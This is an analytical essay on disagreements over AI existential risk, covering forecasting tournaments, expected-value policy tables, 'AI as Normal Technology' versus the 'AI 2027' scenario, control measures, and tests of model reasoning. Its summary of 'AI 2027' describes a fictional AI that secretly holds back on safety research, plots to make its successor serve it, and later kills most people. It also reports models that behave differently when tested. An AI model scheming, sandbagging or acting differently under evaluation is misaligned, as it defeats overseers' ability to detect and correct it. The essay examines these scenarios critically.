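Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, for a total of $8,000 trillion. These figures are invented, but the first two probabilities in the table are estimates from the forecasting project described below.

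| Probability of extinction | Expected benefit | Worth $50 billion? | Worth $20 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $160 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.12% | $960 billion | Yes | No |
| 1 in a million | $800 million | No | No |

A policy costing $50 billion is worthwhile if the probability is above about 0.006%. One costing $20 trillion, such as perhaps a long halt to AI development, needs a probability above 2.5%. People who believe 0.12% and people who believe 20% should agree about the cheap policy and disagree about the expensive one. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism cannot say which estimate is right.

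The share of the risk removed is just as hard to measure. If the policy instead increased the risk by a tenth, for example by moving research to less careful developers, every benefit in the table would become a loss of the same size. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that a government cannot use an overall probability of doom to work out what its actions would change. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

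Multiplying probability by loss also goes wrong when the loss has no limit. If the loss includes 10²⁰ people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, so even a far-fetched story could outweigh every ordinary concern of government. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, as Richards and colleagues did. The same reasoning can also support the opposite action, building a superintelligence faster, because there is some tiny chance that it would prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. The decision would then depend on which of two unmeasurable numbers was larger.

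Price's principle avoids this result because it allows people to ignore a sufficiently improbable danger. Counting only people alive today also helps avoid it, and in the table a one-in-a-million risk does not justify spending even $50 billion. A probability of 0.12%, about 1 in 800, is not tiny in this sense, and the better objection to using it is that nobody knows whether it is close to correct.

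### Forecasters who tried to persuade one another

Several projects have tested whether discussion brings the estimates closer together. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The table combines results from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* with the AI figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

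| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody could check forecasts about 2100 for decades. As evidence, it reports that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

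The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. Readers of the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of a percentage. An institute employee expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament did not test this.

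Some of the short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. This gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' judgement of AI in particular. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of existential risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a good forecasting record cannot yet show whose extinction estimate to trust.

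### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Members of the effective altruism community, including staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, referred the concerned experts. The participants read background material, held video calls and summarized each other's arguments.

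The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussion contributed little even to that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

The groups also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants. To illustrate a fairly informative question, they use a sceptic who starts at 1%. If the answer is yes, the sceptic's estimate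 rises to about 3.4%, still far below 20%, and if it is no, the estimate falls to about 0.4%.

The two groups agreed on more than is clear from these figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant area, how often it would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

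These differences reflected two ways of reasoning about the unfamiliar. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are reference classes of a sort, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

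Not all sceptics with low estimates were relaxed about the risk. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. This fits the calculation above for the cheap policy, but it would not justify a $20 trillion one.

More recent estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure,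 and the second is close to what critics already worry about.

### Causes and forecasts more than facts

A much larger comparison reached a similar conclusion without bringing anyone together. The September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, uses interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and their premises, filling in premises the guest had left unstated. Pairing 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones produced 9,182 pairs, excluding those in which both conclusions came from the same guest.

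In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then identified the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The researchers compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises. If people argued equally about everything they mentioned, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
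|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Premises about present facts were the most common kind, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the root disagreements. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about current technology. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will rise slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a dangerous one.

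The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than 9,182 independent pairs would, and the researchers widened their margins of error to allow for this. Podcast guests are also not a fair sample of either side. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. The comparison covers what people think AI will do but leaves out what they think governments should do about it. Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about which kind of mistake is worse, which is a matter of values.

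*Why They Disagree* suggests that evidence can gradually settle disputes about forecasts and that research can narrow disputes about causes. The adversarial collaboration suggests this will be slow, since answers to even the best questions its participants found for 2030 would close only a small part of the gap between their views. Evidence about present systems does little to settle disagreements about the behavior of much more capable ones.

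### Acting before the evidence arrives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem governments face when AI capabilities improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the report says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. A rule written for one of these cases may be useless or harmful in another.

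Testing does not remove the dilemma. According to the press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. In 2025, according to the same release, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies put the burden of proof on safety, as Price would, but gave up much less than they would have by stopping development.

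The report does not recommend specific policies. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, gave his own views in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said that early signs of deception and cheating in models had turned some theoretical concerns into empirical ones. He also said that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement, as they did with nuclear weapons.

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would therefore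 need ever stricter measures, such as licences for new models and limits on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run.

In their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or it bypasses normal lawmaking through measures such as emergency orders. The more of these signs apply, the stronger the justification must be. They do not reject every precaution. They regard American export controls on chips as modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

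Their main alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also help against hackers and pathogens unrelated to AI, so they meet a test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024, that a policy should do some good even if the existential risk is negligible.

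This is a good argument for starting with resilience, which proponents have little reason to oppose, but it is a less convincing argument for stopping there. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Patching software and screening DNA orders make some attacks harder, but they would do little against a system that people could no longer correct. Computer security improved because people survived damaging attacks and learned from them, and proponents fear they will not get that chance with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has been poor at the cooperation between agencies that resilience requires.

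Both camps reportedly already support transparency rules, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, although the federal government has done little about any of these. Restrictions that take effect only after a specified finding might also appeal to people on both sides. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates, and the concerned group said years without any such demonstrations would reassure them. But such restrictions work only if testers can find the abilities in time, and a model that recognizes a test may not show them.

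## AI as normal technology against forecasts of rapid takeover, 2025 to 2026

The faster AI changes the world outside the laboratory, the less time people would have to find and correct a dangerous system. Two publications from April 2025 disagreed about how fast that change would be. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute's publication series, argued that the largest effects would take decades and that people could stay in control throughout. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described a future in which humans go extinct little more than three years after the first superhuman AI programmer appears.

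### Four stages between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to matter on a similar scale. They argue that AI is a tool rather than something like a new species, and that it will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They divide that process into four stages, and Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give an example of each.

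| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | A code editor with AI built in |
| Adoption | People decide to use the products and learn how | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and ways of working change | Extreme personalization |

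Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last is often the slowest because many people have to agree to the change. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Rapid progress in the laboratory therefore need not bring rapid change outside it. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them moved towards the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was a mistake, because their argument never depended on AI progress stalling. It gains no support from a weak new model and is not refuted by a breakthrough.

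They also saw GPT-5 as evidence about adoption. Before its release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users turned to the slower but better "reasoning" models on a given day, even though they had access to them, according to O'Reilly. GPT-5 chose between models automatically, and use of the reasoning models then rose dramatically. Some barriers to adoption that look like human habit therefore disappear when a company redesigns its product.

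### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change the world. In their view, people's power comes mainly from tools and institutions, and AI is one more tool. A more capable system still needs money, equipment, legal permission and other people's cooperation. Many of these limits are external, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent because it conflates capability with power.

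The distinction between intelligence and power is a good reply to anyone who infers power directly from intelligence, but people can also give AI power. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The executives' formal approval would then be the only remaining limit on its power. The distinction shows that much of the danger would come from delegation, but it doesn't show that people will delegate carefully.

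For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on control instead of alignment. Alignment means giving a system the right goals, while control means limiting the harm it can do whatever its goals are. *AI as Normal Technology* lists several methods:

- auditing and monitoring
- fail-safes and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when something goes wrong
- least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires
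- formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification

For instance, a company could let an AI agent prepare payments but give it no way to send them. This would work equally well whether the agent had misread an invoice or was trying to steal. Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of control does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. If Bainbridge's argument about automation is right, this is worrying, because many of those jobs could consist of watching a machine that seldom fails and does the task better than its supervisor. Automatic safeguards such as least privilege help because they don't depend on a person's attention.

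The same outlook leads them to prefer resilience to restriction. In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that restricting who can have powerful AI relies on a single barrier, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They also fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power and so worsen the inequality they expect AI to cause as a normal technology.

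### How people lose control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed story with two endings, centered on OpenBrain, a fictional American company. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research, hoping that each system will help build the next.

**Automated coding.** In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain's agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. By March 2027 the company has Agent-3, which programs better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because other parts of research, such as choosing which experiments to run, still limit it. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. Overall progress is therefore about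 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 times as fast, which they describe as roughly double.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a single copy of the AI model Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human by September 2027. The fictional company OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Progress would be even faster if OpenBrain had more computing power for experiments.

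In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 becomes misaligned even though nobody designs it to be hostile. Its training rewards success at difficult tasks, but reliably rewards honesty only where someone can check the answer. Agent-4 comes to treat OpenBrain's rules as obstacles, much as an ambitious chief executive treats regulations. When the company has it design its successor, Agent-5, it secretly plans to make the new system serve Agent-4.

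OpenBrain's safety staff find that adding random noise to Agent-4's processing, which should make its work worse, improves its work on some safety research. This suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back. A committee of company and government officials considers the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

In the scenario, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals. In 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other, let their AI systems run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries' systems negotiate a peace deal that replaces both systems with a joint successor, which secretly serves their goals. In mid-2030 the successor decides that people are in the way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

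In the story, the AI waits to kill people until robots can supply its chips and electricity, which partly answers the objection that it would need people for that work. Eli Lifland, one of the story's writers, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the systems are in no hurry and first make sure they can survive alone.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, catches them contradicting one another, and shuts them down. It replaces them with a less capable system that reasons in readable English. The government also closes five rival American projects and transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This hopeful ending therefore depends on the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid. *AI 2027* adds that the ending is not a recommendation.

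The writers did not expect events to follow either version closely. Lifland described a trade-off in which each added detail makes a story easier to criticize but less likely to come true. He thought the particular goals they gave the AI were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. They also tried to write a safe ending with a longer pause, but could not make the politics realistic.

### Whether a company would keep its safeguards

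Much of *AI 2027* is about over-trust. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because Agent-4 is the best hacker available, which violates the principle of least privilege. Later, people grow more confident with every week that passes without a betrayal. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that such trust would be disastrous and still answer that people can refuse each step. Kokotajlo and colleagues think competition would make refusal unlikely.

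This disagreement is more about institutions than technology, and there is evidence on both sides. Uber switched off a car's automatic brakes and reduced its crew, and hundreds of hospitals installed a sepsis alarm with little independent evidence that it worked. Neither Uber nor the hospitals faced anything like a race with a foreign power. But Uber's safeguards became a public issue after one death, and judges quickly began punishing invented citations. Those corrections happened because the failures were visible. If a system deliberately behaved well until it was too strong to stop, there would be no visible failure to prompt a correction in time.

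The physical half of the story is easier to doubt because factories, unlike software, can't be copied in minutes. They need land, minerals, machinery and trained workers, yet in the story new factories are producing a million robots a month within about a year of Agent-5's appearance. This is possible in the story because both governments waive regulations under military pressure. Waivers would remove some of the external limits in the normal-technology account, but mines and power stations would still take time to build.

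### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a weak claim that is almost tautological to those who share it. This makes it hard to test, as does their insistence that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. But they also make two specific predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

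Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed the point, because human ability depends on tools as well as biology. They think elections are unpredictable mainly because of chance and missing data, so extra computation helps much less than it does in chess.

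*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, argues that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are already failing. It cites an estimate that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually persuaded people better than human debaters did. Neither result quite refutes the predictions, because matching the best forecasters is not the same as clearly beating a well-equipped team, and changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting that person to act against their own interests. Both results still count against the predictions, and the one about forecasting may soon be properly tested.

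*AI 2027* is easier to test because it gives dates. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared it with events and estimated that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well. The chapter for mid-2026 predicted that China would merge its AI companies' research, which apparently did not happen. The scenario also predicted a rise in public attention to AI, but a survey showed none.

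A few months earlier the group had put the pace at about 65%, but it then changed some of the predictions it counted, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The good early record also supports only part of the story, because by mid-2026 events had tested the forecasts about coding, computing power and company growth, but not whether automated research would produce superintelligence within months or whether the result would be misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was strikingly accurate on technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

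### How the dates moved

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the *AI 2027* forecast for the end of the world had been pushed back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several articles compared two different statistics. The year 2027 was roughly the mode of the forecasts, the single most likely year. The later dates were medians, by which the forecasters thought the event had an even chance of having happened. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a later median than mode, so comparing the two exaggerates the change.

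The medians did move. The table shows them for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row is approximate, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that these medians moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reason was that AI agents were progressing faster at coding. The update also forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for that moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early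 2032 to mid-2030. The mid-2026 update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

One of the group's methods is simple enough to follow by hand. It starts from the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and assumes that the uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

In mid-2026 Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. These figures put the automated coder 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, away, in spring 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible value, the wait would be 44 months. Keeping the uplift at 2 but doubling the doubling time gives 42 months. Even quite pessimistic inputs put the date around 2030, provided growth stays exponential.

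That assumption matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. The doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of coding tasks AI can do, gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. One member lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% because that seemed overconfident.

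Since mid-2026 the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. This makes them more useful for judging what a policy might achieve. But if what they predict arrives late after new regulation, the delay would no longer be clear evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

### Diffusion in practice

Software is a hard test of the claim that AI's effects come slowly, because programmers adopted AI early and it is very good at their work. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, reached an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Such fast adoption is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, since people can buy a product without reorganizing their work around it.

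Jobs have changed more slowly. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that AI already wrote most code, yet the number of employed software engineers was still growing. He explains this by describing their work as a "sandwich" of three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. He says AI has shrunk the middle layer, and the outer two have expanded to fill the time saved. Thompson reports that employment and wages are also still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

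A rough calculation shows how much the outer layers can hold back the gains. Suppose each layer takes a third of the work, as Narayanan roughly estimates, and AI makes only the middle one three times as fast. Output then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 3)) ≈ 1.29

or about 29%. The formula also sets a ceiling. Even if writing code took no time at all, output could rise by only 50% unless AI also sped up the deciding or the delivering.

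Mounk, the interviewer, asked why AI would not take over the outer layers too, perhaps in new companies designed around it. Nobody can tell from present data whether it will. An AI that chose good projects and checked its own work reliably would remove the ceiling, although someone might still have to be legally responsible for the result.

The employment figures are evidence against forecasts that AI will make skilled workers unnecessary within a year or two. They are much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, where the decisive changes happen inside one company. In October 2027 of that scenario, Agent-4 is already plotting, but unemployment is up by only one percentage point over the year. AI developers also belong to the sector that adopts AI fastest, and their products can speed up research before hospitals or farmers adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor say their economic and safety arguments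 barely overlap, so a reader can accept either without the other.

### Replies in 2026 and the question of self-improvement

Thompson called *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI. He then asked what would follow if it was wrong, and set out the case that AI able to write its own code could start a cycle of self-improvement.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but very little about the technology they adopt. It argues that a change can begin gradually and still be unlike any before it, and that AI differs from electricity because it imitates thought instead of giving people a better tool to think with. This is a fair criticism of inferring that AI is normal because its adoption is slow. But slow adoption matters for safety whether or not AI is normal, because it gives people time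 to notice mistakes.

oliviahelens also attacks the idea that people will keep up by using AI as a tool. For years after computers beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the person had stopped adding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which fast computation is decisive. The essay replies that AI has also far outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not the obstacle. That shows chess is not unique, though a prediction about a protein can be checked against experiment, while a decision about what a company should do often has no such test.

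Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to avoid poorly controlled AI because it will make too many errors to be profitable. The essay's best practical point is that a company in a race may accept errors in exchange for speed, and that armed forces and ordinary users already give AI access to important tasks. Even so, the essay allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improvement has shifted. In their 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because better technical design could not overcome external bottlenecks. They also said that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was more cautious. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless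 and until" a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones.

This is a real concession, because it means that the event proponents fear most could break the framework. It also makes the framework easier to test, at a time when AI companies are reporting measured gains in their own research. But the concession is limited, since Narayanan said he was not very worried about self-improvement and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. That may well be true, but it does not address the fear in *AI 2027*, where most people keep their jobs until after they have lost control.

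## Capability and reliability, 2018 to 2026

Narayanan accepts that the normal-technology account may stop working if AI begins to speed up its own development. Other critics doubted that AI would get that far, because they expected the methods behind today's systems to hit limits that more data and computing power could not remove. Several of their claims can now be checked, and most of those about what deep learning could not do have failed. Complaints that AI systems fail unpredictably have held up better, but they concern reliability rather than capability. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, while capability is what it can do at its best or on average.

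### Ten limits of deep learning

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limits of the method and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". He argued that a neural network does well on cases close to its training examples but fails on cases further away. In a 1997 experiment, he had trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then repeated some new even numbers correctly but got all the odd ones wrong, turning 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to end every answer in 0.

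Marcus saw the same weakness in the much larger systems of 2017. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. The average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems fell from 75% to 36% when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages. Marcus also complained that deep learning needed thousands of examples to learn what a person can learn from one definition, and that it had "little to offer" on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

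He qualified most of these points with "thus far". They were fair descriptions of the systems of the time, but their record as predictions is mixed.

| Marcus's claim in 2018 | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Failed |
| It has little to offer on common-sense questions | Failed; chatbots answer his examples easily |
| It cannot learn an abstract idea from a definition | Failed; a chatbot can use a new word after one definition, though training it takes more text than anyone could read |
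| Its inner workings are opaque | Largely stands |
| Its answers often cannot be fully trusted | Stands, as invented court citations and the attacks on KataGo show |
| It needs other techniques to reach general intelligence | Unsettled |

The last claim is unsettled because today's systems combine neural networks with other techniques. A model can run code, search the web or send a proof to a program that checks it. Marcus could count these as the extra tools he asked for, while a defender of deep learning could answer that a neural network still does the reasoning and selects the tools.

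### Apple's tests of reasoning

In October 2024 Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested whether language models understood the school mathematics problems they were solving. The researchers turned questions from a standard test into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same question and usually fell when the numbers changed.

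The 2024 paper "GSM-Symbolic" tested language models on grade-school maths problems and reported that accuracy fell when the numbers were changed, and much further when an irrelevant detail was added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this lowered one small model's accuracy by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, by about 17.

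The researchers suggested that language models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. The drop in accuracy was real and closely resembled what Jia and Liang had found seven years earlier. But it doesn't establish that explanation, because irrelevant details also mislead schoolchildren, and the stronger model's accuracy fell much less than the weaker model's.

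A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles that researchers could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles both kinds scored zero, and giving the models the correct procedure did not help.

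Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the full list of moves for a large stack was longer than the models could print, and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did well when he asked for a short program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but these objections were serious. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that models easily solved very large, solvable river-crossing puzzles but still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. The original paper had therefore exaggerated the collapse, but the models of 2025 still had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a mistake.

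### Proofs, exams and software in 2026

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude, guiding the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Claude could not have copied the argument, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Critics can still say that language models reason differently from people, but can no longer claim that an inability to reason logically limits what the models can achieve.

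Test scores rose quickly too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model could use tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

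Models can also finish much longer software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines into a different programming language in 11 days. Robots have improved too. In 2018, Marcus complained that they did little more than play music, sweep floors and bid on advertisements. Import AI (2026) describes robots that folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate over 785 attempts. Their makers say the remaining failures come from unusual cases that appear only after repeated use in the real world.

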